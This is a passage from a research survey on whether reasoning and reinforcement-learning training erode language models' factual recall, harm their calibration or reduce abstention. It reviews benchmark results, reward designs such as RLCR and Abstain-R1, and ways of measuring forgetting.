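| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.54 → 69.89 | 30.15 → 46.39 | 23.52 → 31.44 | 5.43 → 4.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.86 → 65.85 | 22.79 → 36.91 | 21.07 → 27.48 | 3.56 → 4.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.39 → 59.94 | 21.42 → 34.12 | 16.96 → 22.27 | 4.15 → 3.88 |

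Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the reference answers helped much less than RL, leaving Llama at 29.45% on Natural Questions. RL also helped larger models, raising Qwen2.5-72B from 34.64% to 49.61% on the same set. The exception was SimpleQA, where the models answered so few questions correctly that there were few correct answers for RL to reward.

Most of the gain seems to come from raising the probability of correct answers the models could already produce. Before training, the models needed 16 or 32 samples on Natural Questions to match what they achieved with one or two after training, and by 256 samples the gap between the untrained and trained models had narrowed substantially. RL was more likely to fix a wrong answer if the right one had already appeared among 128 earlier samples. It made the right answer the model's first choice in about 52% of cases where that answer had appeared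 9 to 16 times, and in 6–13% of cases where it had never appeared.

The hardest training questions, the roughly 18% for which none of the 128 earlier samples was correct, were nevertheless the most useful. Training on them alone produced about 83% of the gain from the full set. The model did answer some of them correctly during training, and GRPO strongly rewards rare successes. That strong reward is also why the models in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments memorised more falsehoods on hard questions. Moderately hard questions alone produced 70% of the full gain and easy ones 31%, so the contributions overlap.

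Part of the improvement may come from clearer answers. The judge accepted 45 of 100 answers from before training and 59 of 100 from after it, a rise of 14, while human graders accepted 56 and 64, a rise of 8. The samples are small, but they suggest that the judge rejected more correct answers before training and so exaggerated the gain. The choice of reward also matters. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the reference, Llama reached just 32.12% on Natural Questions.

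Practice on one question set improved recall on the others, again except for SimpleQA. But this transfer may depend on practising recall itself. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO and a 72-billion-parameter judge to train Qwen2.5-7B on multi-step questions that came with some related facts. The model's score rose only from 51.6% to 52.0% on TriviaQA and fell from 28.7% to 28.5% on Natural Questions. When they first trained the model to write out missing facts, and then to reason, it scored 59.5% and 33.2%. Standard GRPO did raise Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA score from 50.9% to 61.4%, so transfer was not weak in every model.

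### Training the trace for recall

Reasoning models may also have room to improve at recall because developers train their reasoning mainly on mathematics and code. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. This raised average recall by 0.8 points across TriviaQA and Natural Questions. In mathematics, it lowered three models' scores and raised GPT-5.2's. Ma and Hewitt conclude that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, though the effect is small.

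Training had a larger effect. Ma and Hewitt used RL to train a LoRA adapter for GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, with a reward based only on the final answer. They scored each reply by having a second model extract one answer, then checking whether that answer contained a reference answer. By this measure, recall rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. The change on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not statistically significant. Accuracy in mathematics also rose, from 80.9% to 83.9%.

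The trained model's traces were slightly longer, but Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the reasoning. Often the model reached the right answer sooner. For example, when asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model brought up Rabindranath Tagore and then answered with an invented "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model named Rudyard Kipling immediately.

Imitation worked less well. SFT on the model's own successful traces raised TriviaQA recall to 63.8%. Recall was about 26% after SFT on bare answers, with a few words of filler in place of the trace. The original model scored 45.2% when Ma and Hewitt suppressed its trace, so the missing trace doesn't explain the whole drop.

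### Finding a path through stored knowledge

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that RL teaches models to search their memory in steps. For example, when asked what medical procedure code 57.95 stands for, DeepSeek-V3 chose an eye operation. DeepSeek-R1 first recalled that codes 55 to 59 cover the urinary system and 57 covers the bladder, then correctly chose the replacement of a urinary catheter.

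If an instruction-tuned model has the same facts as a reasoning model but doesn't search for them, instructions on how to search should help it catch up with the reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues compared eight pairs of instruction-tuned and reasoning models under several prompts. In the direct prompt, they asked only for the answer. In the guided prompt, they asked the model to recall the relevant categories or facts first. The table shows four pairs in which the two models have separate weights. Each cell gives the percentage correct for the instruction-tuned model and then for the reasoning model, based on the majority answer from three runs. MedConceptsQA is a multiple-choice test of medical codes.

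| Pair | PopQA, direct | PopQA, guided | MedConceptsQA, direct | MedConceptsQA, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 43.0 / 51.3 | 56.9 / 56.9 | 54.1 / 77.8 | 71.7 / 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.2 / 38.6 | 31.0 / 37.5 | 37.9 / 48.2 | 46.9 / 50.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 42.9 / 49.4 | 54.1 / 56.7 | 54.2 / 64.1 | 63.1 / 58.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 50.7 / 58.0 | 56.6 / 65.2 | 59.5 / 83.4 | 75.0 / 83.0 |

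Guidance usually closed much of the gap, so the instruction-tuned models must have stored many of the facts they missed. It helped least on PopQA for Kimi-K2, whose reasoning version still led by 8.6 points. The medical results also involve some inference. In the example above, the wrong options concerned other parts of the body, so a model could choose correctly if it knew only that the code concerned the bladder.

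The advantage of reasoning depended on how far a model had to search. Zhang and colleagues gave models two patent codes, asked for the nearest category that contained both, and scored how well each model reproduced the path between them, from 0 to 1. On the shortest paths, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.865 and R1 scored 0.725. R1 led on paths of four steps or more, and was 0.107 ahead at six. Each length had only 20 questions, but the result on short paths hints that reasoning models may be worse at some simple recall.

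Because the models in each pair differ in more than RL, Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-8B-Instruct. They used RL to train the model on 731 PopQA questions that it had got wrong three times and whose subject and answer never appeared near each other in Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. They then tested it on 208 questions that it had also got wrong three times, but about facts that appeared often in Dolma. The training and test questions asked for different kinds of facts, such as film directors in training and composers in the test.

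The model answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly after RL and 0.96% after SFT on the same training questions. Since training had not covered the tested facts, the model had probably stored them already. But Dolma only approximates Qwen's pretraining data. RL also rewarded any response that contained a correct answer, which could encourage a model to name several candidates.

### Whether these gains rule out erosion

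Turning reasoning off does not restore the model to its state before reasoning training, because both modes use the same post-trained weights. For example, a model might answer 50% of questions correctly before this training, then 40% with reasoning off and 48% with it on afterward. Comparing only the two modes would show an eight-point gain from reasoning, but even with reasoning on, the model scores two points lower than it did before training. A large gap between the modes could even result from erosion, if training weakened direct recall and made the model depend on its reasoning trace.

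This objection applies to all of Gekhman and colleagues' results, to those of Calderon and colleagues, and to Ma and Hewitt's comparisons without training. It also applies to some of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which is one model in two modes. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models often write out their reasoning even with reasoning switched off, especially on open-ended questions, so on/off comparisons may understate how much a reasoning trace adds.

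Yang and colleagues avoid this problem because they compared each model's weights before and after RL and had it answer directly both times. But they trained on factual questions, so their results show that RL can improve recall when recall is rewarded, but don't show what happens when the reward depends on algebra. Ma and Hewitt's training experiment has the same limitation. GPT-OSS-20B was also already a reasoning model when they began, so their ten-point gain could partly come from recovering facts that earlier training had made harder to reach.

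Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiment has the same limitation, and its test could not have detected forgetting. The model had failed every test question beforehand, so its score could only stay at zero or rise.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of released models comes closest to answering both objections. In the pairs with separate weights, developers had trained the reasoning models for general reasoning rather than for these factual tests. The comparison still falls short of a before-and-after test, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the models' full training recipes are not public. R1 and DeepSeek-V3, for example, share only a base model. The direct prompt also favours reasoning models, which can write a trace before they answer. The guided prompt is fairer, and with it R1 and V3 tied on PopQA. The tie is evidence against a large overall loss of recall, but it doesn't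 support the claim that reasoning training improved recall.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the pretrained base model of Qwen2.5-32B. With the guided prompt, it answered 29.9% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 37.5% for the reasoning version. Some of that difference is probably because the reasoning version follows instructions better. On the four-option medical test, the base model scored 22.1% with the direct prompt, below the 25% expected from guessing. When Yao and colleagues gave the same base model example answers to follow, it did better on TriviaQA than DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RL alone.

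## The case that the damage is to calibration, not to knowledge

Some researchers think reasoning training leaves a model's facts mostly intact but makes it worse at judging when to abstain. Such a model gives more wrong answers because it has stopped saying "I don't know" to questions it could never answer.

The best-known figures come from the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report released with the two models in April 2025. OpenAI (2025) compared o3 and o4-mini with the older o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The table gives the results as percentages.

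| Model | PersonQA, correct | PersonQA, hallucinated | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 47 | 44 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 49 | 51 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 20 | 79 |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results to its size, since smaller models have less knowledge. It said o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate and more inaccurate ones. If both columns are shares of all questions, as their sums suggest, o1 left 37% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. o3 gained 12 points in correct answers and 17 in wrong ones. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives o1 a score of 31 and o3 a score of 26. o3 therefore seems to have at least as much knowledge as o1 and to guess more. But o1 was already a reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't show what reasoning training did to either of them.

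More guessing also can't explain every loss. A model that keeps its facts and just abstains less often should get at least as many questions right as before. The number of TriviaQA questions MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered correctly fell by about two thirds, so something other than its willingness to answer must have changed.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0.

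Now suppose a wrong answer costs c points. The expected score from answering becomes

p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only if

p > c/(1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 points and to 90% with a penalty of 9 points.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks use the first scoring rule, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. RLVR usually applies the same rule during training. Suppose a model responds 16 times to an obscure question, with ten abstentions, five wrong guesses and one correct guess. Under GRPO, the correct guess gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 responses get −0.26 each, so training discourages abstentions as much as errors. If the model abstains all 16 times, every advantage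 is zero and its behaviour doesn't change.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why there are so many questions to guess at. They treat a language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, no classifier can do better than chance, which is a misclassification rate of one half. With one true date and 364 false ones, the bound is about 99.7% for a calibrated model that always names a date. In a simplified setting, they show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Later training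 could teach the model to abstain on such facts, but a reward that gives nothing for abstaining works against this.

The *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment on four reasoning models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This consistency check reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 5 to 28 when each error carried a one-point penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. With the one-point penalty stated, GPT-5 scored 18 without the check and 30 with it. The models partly adjusted to the stated penalties, but with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had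 never answered.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, starts from other findings about unreliable models and also calls for benchmarks that give credit for abstaining. He points out that the threshold is a classical result that Chow published in 1970. He considers the objection that developers have already improved abstention through post-training, without benchmark reform. He accepts that this has narrowed the gap but conjectures that it doesn't help on questions where a model is confident but wrong.

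The incentive alone doesn't show that training on mathematics changes how a model handles factual questions. Most mathematics problems in training have an answer, and if a model rarely abstains on them, there are few abstentions for the reward to discourage. The habit of always answering mathematics problems would have to carry over to factual questions.

### Abstaining on unanswerable questions

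Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested whether it does. They combined 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some lack necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or have no known answer. They also made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science problems by deleting everything except the final question. The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

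Reasoning fine-tuning reduced abstention by 24% on average across only two pairs of models: R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science, where s1.1's accuracy rose. However, both fine-tuned models learned by imitating reasoning traces, so rewards for correct answers did not directly cause the fall. They may have learned to abstain less by copying teacher models trained with reinforcement learning.

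The evidence on RLVR comes from Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. They started with Llama 3.1 8B and applied SFT, then trained the model to prefer better responses over worse ones, and finally used RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program could check. Abstention mostly improved over the first two stages, except on questions with missing context, where it dropped sharply during SFT. Abstention then declined after RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in the version with 70 billion weights. This is better evidence than the 24% average because it compares one model immediately before and after RLVR, although it covers only one training recipe.

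Ravikumar describes a similar result from Yin and colleagues (2026), in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call software tools they didn't have. In both cases, training on problems with checkable answers made models worse at recognising when they couldn't do what a user asked.

More reasoning didn't help s1.1 abstain either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised its limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but abstention stayed level on one set of altered mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Reasoning traces often contained doubt before a definite final answer, which might mean that the models detected that a question was unanswerable but answered anyway. But the doubt was a poor guide to which questions were unanswerable, because counting it as abstention also flagged more answerable questions,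 especially for s1.1, which its developers had trained to second-guess itself.

Telling models when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. Part of the problem therefore seems to be default behavior that instructions can change, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such instructions fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

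These results are only indirect evidence about factual recall. A model has to read carefully to notice that a question omits the dog's weight, whereas it has to recognise a gap in its own memory to abstain when asked about an obscure award winner. It could get worse at one of these and not the other.

### Does reasoning training make confidence less accurate?

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured confidence directly by asking each model to state it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary RLVR and with their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). In one experiment, they trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions after removing some of the supplied paragraphs needed to answer them. In the other, they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each model on the kind of question it had trained on and on other question sets, including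 TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

| Training questions | Model | Accuracy, same kind | ECE, same kind | Accuracy, other kinds | ECE, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
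| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLVR on mathematics raised average accuracy on the other question sets by 4.7 points, but it also raised calibration error on them from 0.45 to 0.49. This fits the view that training harms calibration but not knowledge, though accuracy could still have fallen on some sets.

The harm to calibration was small, however, because the base model was already poorly calibrated. After RLVR on HotpotQA, the calibration error almost exactly equals the share of wrong answers: 0.37 with 37.0% wrong, and 0.46 with 46.1% wrong. A model would get these figures if it reported 100% confidence every time. The base model's figures imply an average confidence of roughly 93%. RLVR thus made already uninformative confidence scores constant. Calibration error on HotpotQA itself fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose, not because the confidence scores became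 more informative.

Stated confidence is also a hard test for a base model, because nobody has trained it to report its confidence. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring agreement between repeated answers, but their results were mixed, and the figures from their probes of internal uncertainty are unusable.

Other studies suggest that reasoning can improve calibration. According to Damani and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues (2025) and Mei and colleagues (2025) both found that reasoning models became better calibrated when they examined their own uncertainty, though Mei and colleagues also found that deeper reasoning could make them more overconfident. Damani and colleagues saw a modest benefit when they told the HotpotQA-trained RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA. On the other question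 sets it fell from 0.46 to 0.39, which is about the same as the base model's error without the analysis. These findings concern what a model writes when it answers, so the training itself could still harm calibration.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

RLCR changes the reward so that overconfidence costs something. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

R = y − (q − y)²

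where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of success. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

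Not every scoring rule for confidence has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores −0.19 on average, even if the model accurately reports 50% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so the model would do better by giving an answer it knew to be false.

RLCR's accuracy was within a point of RLVR's on the kind of question each model had trained on, and its calibration error was far lower everywhere. On unfamiliar questions, its error was still 0.21 to 0.25, and models sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers. RLCR also doesn't teach models to abstain. If a model gives an answer that has probability p of being correct and reports that probability honestly, its expected reward is p². This is never negative, so the model still answers and leaves the user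 to decide how much confidence is enough.

One variant did reduce accuracy on other kinds of question. Damani and colleagues briefly trained the model with SFT on 500 examples, with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, before applying RLCR on mathematics. This version had the lowest calibration error on the other question sets, 0.18, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, four points below the base model and seven below RLCR without the SFT. Damani and colleagues suggest catastrophic forgetting as a possible cause.

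### Rewarding abstention

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, reward abstention itself. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by SFT on 4,600 examples of when to answer and when to abstain. They then applied GRPO to a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Besides a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
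|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation of what is missing | −1 | 1 |

On the researchers' own test, the model's refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. It also wrongly refused slightly more answerable questions (20.4%, up from 18.8%). Liang and colleagues conclude that the better refusals didn't reduce accuracy. But when they left the unanswerable questions out of training, accuracy reached 67.5%, and the model refused only 4.4% of unanswerable questions. Training the model to abstain therefore made it about ten points less accurate than training it on answerable questions alone.

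The version without unanswerable questions also shows the effect of ordinary reasoning training on this model, which was to raise accuracy by almost 19 points and halve appropriate refusals. Larger models differ in the same direction. DeepSeek-R1 refused fewer unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-V3 on all three tests that Liang and colleagues used. The gap was largest on Abstain-QA, where R1 refused 9.1% and V3 refused 31.2%. R1 was also more accurate on that test's answerable questions, at 83.4% compared with 77.5%. As in earlier comparisons, the two models share a base but differ in more than their reasoning training.

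The original 3B model had much of the ability to abstain without training. Five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised its refusals from 9.4% to 59.2%. Some of this gain may come from learning the required format, since Liang and colleagues counted an "I don't know" only if it was in that format.

Abstain-R1's reward teaches a model to recognise defective questions, not to abstain when it can't recall a fact. If a question has an answer that the model can't recall, responding "I don't know" loses a point, while a wrong guess loses nothing. KnowRL's reward is better suited to forgotten or unknown facts because it scores a refusal above a wrong answer.

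### Frontier models in late 2026

Reasoning training doesn't inevitably make models guess. GPT-5-mini, a later reasoning model, abstained far more often than o4-mini on both SimpleQA Verified and the full SimpleQA. On the full set, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports abstention rates of 52% for GPT-5-mini and 1% for o4-mini, with o4-mini slightly more accurate. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the questions, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. It had been abstaining on questions that it could answer correctly when told to guess.

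*AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains scores 0. At its launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0. In a ranking from late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

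Some of that progress came from abstaining more often. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 56% and 55% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis, but their index scores were 16 and 33. This implies that wrong answers fell from about 40% of the questions to 22%. Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly, which implies about 22% wrong and 10% unanswered. Its recall was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but when it didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer about twice as often as it abstained.

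A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of how much a model knows. In another 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, with only about a billion weights.

An answer's wording is a poor guide to whether it is a guess. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedges were somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But a reader given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, who picked the less hedged as correct and tossed a coin for ties, would be right only 56% of the time.

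Models can get better at withholding wrong answers when a prompt makes the stakes explicit. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4. The prompt also asked for a confidence level and included some principles of honesty. Without these instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of PopQA questions, and 53.3% of its answers were wrong. With them, it answered 56.4%, and 35.5% of those answers were wrong. The researchers also asked for a best guess after each abstention, and found that the model had withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right.

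GPT-5 mini therefore had some information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong, and a prompt was enough to make it use that information. It was still overconfident. With those payoffs, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% likely to be right, which would keep wrong answers below 30% of the answers it gives.

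## Is a fact the model no longer gives deleted or only out of reach?

A model that stops naming the right capital of a country may have lost the fact, or may still have it stored in its weights but fail to produce it. The three views differ on this. If reasoning training deletes facts, only fresh training on those facts can restore them. If it only puts them out of reach, a better prompt or a little practice on other facts might be enough to recover them. If it mainly makes a model guess more, few of the facts it used to give should be missing.

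### Counting losses question by question

A model that forgets who one president was and learns who another was keeps the same average score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured both changes by comparing models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions before and after training. They measured forgetting as the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and also measured the share that went from wrong to right. The first share minus the second equals the fall in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 70% could mean that a model lost 10% of the questions and gained none, or that it lost 25% and gained 15%.

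Some of these changes come from lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there should then be one lucky one, so at accuracy a, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. To estimate how many of them turn into errors, they multiply by the share of wrong answers after training:

chance forgetting = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

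Harmon and colleagues subtract this chance term from raw forgetting and set any negative result to zero. With four options and a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, the chance term is 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 0.02, so raw forgetting of 10% becomes 8%. They give about 6% for this case, which doesn't match their formula.

The formula probably also subtracts too little. It assumes that the model will miss 30% of the questions it first guessed right, the same rate as for all questions. But if the model still doesn't know the answers, it will guess wrong 75% of the time, which raises the chance term from 0.02 to 0.05. By the same reasoning, if a model took the test twice with no training in between, guessed afresh each time and scored 80% both times, the formula would show that it had forgotten 3.7% of the questions. A small amount of measured forgetting is therefore weak evidence that training had any effect.

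### How much models lose

Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks.

| Training | Example models | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math | Low to moderate | Low |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Low to moderate | Moderate, highest in mathematics |
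| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B, models distilled from R1 | Mostly low | Large in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, LIMO | Low | Low |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker, OpenCodeReasoner, Intellect-2 | Mixed | Mixed |

These losses are much smaller than the near-total interference in the 1989 arithmetic experiment. In the last row, the OpenThinker models, whose training data covered several fields, had small to moderate losses and moderate gains. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on code, lost a lot and gained little. Intellect-2 hardly changed, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training had little effect of any kind. They found no single factor to explain the differences, and averaging the weights from before and after training did not reliably reduce the losses.

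Forgetting was highest in the categories "culture" and "knowledge", but this is less direct evidence that training erodes facts than it appears from the category names. "Culture" consists of one task about sports and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" combines two sets of general-knowledge questions with a reading test and an object-counting exercise. Questions on history, law and medicine belong to other categories, where losses were generally lower.

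The comparisons with base models are also uneven. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions that supplies most of the academic subjects, the base models answered directly, while the trained models wrote out their reasoning first. This could inflate the gains and hide some losses, because reasoning can recover facts that a direct answer misses. The benchmark questions are all multiple choice, so they mostly test whether a model recognises a fact, which is easier than recalling it.

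Many apparent losses were failures to follow the answer format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO, seemed to forget across many categories, but it often failed to follow the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. When the options were numbers, the OpenCodeReasoner models gave the number instead of the letter the grader required. Other code models put their answers inside Python programs. Harmon and colleagues also tried two ways of prompting models that had gone through extra pretraining on code. These models appeared to forget a great deal with a plain chat prompt, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may capture a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has.

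### Losses beyond facts

Training can change a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) count any harmful change in a model as forgetting, including in how it follows instructions or handles other languages. They trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the largest with 80 billion weights, on mixtures of general and legal or medical data. They compared SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour better responses over worse ones.

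After legal training, the largest Qwen model scored 0.4% higher than before on a test of academic knowledge but 16.4% lower on tests in other languages. All percentages here are relative to the model's original score. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused the most drift. It lowered "parametric knowledge" scores by an average of 4.3% in the Llama models and 11.3% in the Gemma models, but the drop came mainly from the mathematics and programming tests. Only one of the six tests in that category, PopQA, asks for a fact without offering options.

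Some of the drift isn't clearly harmful. Thede and colleagues gave models a long text with the final question cut off and measured how often they attempted a response. After legal SFT, the Gemma models attempted one 54.9% less often and tended to refuse instead. CapTrack scores this as a loss, but a test of abstention would probably count it as a gain. Thede and colleagues say that such changes can reflect a more cautious default, and that models whose default behaviour had changed often kept their abilities when given a suitable prompt.

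Further training also reversed some of the losses. The Llama models' score for following instructions was down 13.5% after SFT, but only 1.7% after a further round of DPO. The ability may have survived SFT, although the DPO round used 126,000 examples, which is enough to have taught it again. In a small test of GRPO on legal data, three models drifted by about 4% on average, roughly as much as with DPO. CapTrack does not cover training on mathematics alone.

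### Asking again and asking differently

The easiest way to look for a missing fact is to ask the model for it many times. If the right answer turns up, the model can still produce it, but possibly only by luck. A model that samples 100 answers to a question about someone's nationality will probably name the right country even if it learned nothing about the person. To rule out luck, researchers need to know how often the model gets the right answer for comparable facts it never learned.

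Failing to recover an answer through repeated sampling proves even less. If an answer has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each sample, 128 samples will miss it 88% of the time, and 1,000 samples will miss it 37% of the time. This may be why reinforcement learning could bring out some answers that Yang and colleagues had not seen in 128 earlier samples.

Changing the prompt can recover facts that repeating it doesn't. According to *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that fine-tuning makes a model more likely to treat a prompt as one of the tasks in its new training data. An ability that seems lost can then return when the prompt looks different. The code models that improved when given worked examples fit this account.

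The Wikipedia passages that Calderon and colleagues used are especially favourable prompts, but they can also help a model guess, so a correct completion doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. However, with the same passages, the smallest Gemma 3 model, with a billion weights, failed on 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion version failed on 23%. The passages alone therefore don't reveal most of the answers, though a larger model may also be better at inferring them.

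The same study shows which facts are most easily mistaken for missing ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without a reasoning trace, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Models also did worse when a question reversed the order of the source text, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club when the text names the band first. They did not do worse on reversed questions that were multiple-choice. If a model stops giving an obscure fact after training, that is therefore weak evidence of deletion until someone has tried the original wording and a multiple-choice version.

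Calderon and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results don't show whether reasoning training widens or narrows the gap between storage and recall.

### Reading internal states

A probe bypasses the model's own answer by reading its internal activity, for example to predict whether a proposed answer is correct. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to look for facts that three models with 7 to 9 billion weights held but didn't express. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then scored every answer and measured knowledge as

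K = pairs in which the correct answer outscores the wrong one / all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The list contained two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to generate them put the correct answer above the wrong one in three pairs, for a K of 0.375, while the probe did so in all eight.

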